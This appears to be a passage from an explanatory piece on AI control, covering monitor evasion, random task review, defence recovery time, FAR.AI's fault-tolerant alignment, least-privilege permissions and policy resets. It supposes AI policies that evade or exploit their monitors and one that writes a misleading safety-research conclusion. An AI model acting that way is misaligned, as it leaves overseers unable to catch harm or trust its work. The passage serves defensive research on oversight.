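Similar measures are available for monitoring. If a policy has no permission to delete backups, its monitor doesn't have to recognise every way of deleting them. Reviewing a random sample of tasks also sets a minimum chance of capture that doesn't depend on the monitor, provided the reviewers recognise the harm and act in time. With s = 5% in the earlier formula, reviewing 10% of attempts would limit the chance of success before capture to at most about 33%, even if the monitor never raised an alarm. Retraining the monitor is less certain to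 help, because a new monitor trained on similar data may have the same gaps.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose judging defences partly by how quickly they recover. The best image defence they cite for handling many kinds of attack kept only 3.3% accuracy against the worst attack in a broad test. They call a defence resilient if it keeps its protection against known attacks, offers some protection against a new one, recovers within a set time, and stays accurate on ordinary inputs throughout.

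The recovery time starts when the new attack first appears, so it includes the time taken to discover it. For a monitor, discovery could take up most of the recovery time, because evasion by definition raises no alarm. Suppose a new kind of evasion occurs ten times a day, and the developers take 30 days to discover it and two days to update the monitor. The monitor will miss 320 incidents, and updating it twice as fast would have caught only ten of them. Reviewing a random 1% of tasks would uncover the evasion after 100 incidents on average, or ten days, if the reviewers recognise it. Incidents before the update could still cause irreversible harm.

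FAR.AI also favours this approach, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment. In 2023 it estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain. Besides isolating monitors and using several kinds, it recommends giving each system only the permissions it needs. Some core component must still be trustworthy, but a small component is easier to secure than the whole system.

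When a monitor has to provide a training signal, FAR.AI suggests periodically returning the policy to an earlier version and retraining it with the latest monitor. If the policy had learned to exploit a weakness that the developers have since fixed, the reset would remove that habit, and the new monitor would no longer reward it. The monitor then doesn't have to resist every new attack the first time, as long as the same attack doesn't keep working. Comparing the old and new policies could also reveal weaknesses, because a large difference suggests that one of them exploited its monitor. But the developers have to repeat the training, and the policy may find another weakness, as new Go adversaries did after each round of defence.

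Permissions also can't prevent harm that a policy can do with the access its job requires. A policy that helps with safety research may need only a text editor to write a misleading conclusion, and its developers would still depend on a monitor or a reader to notice it.
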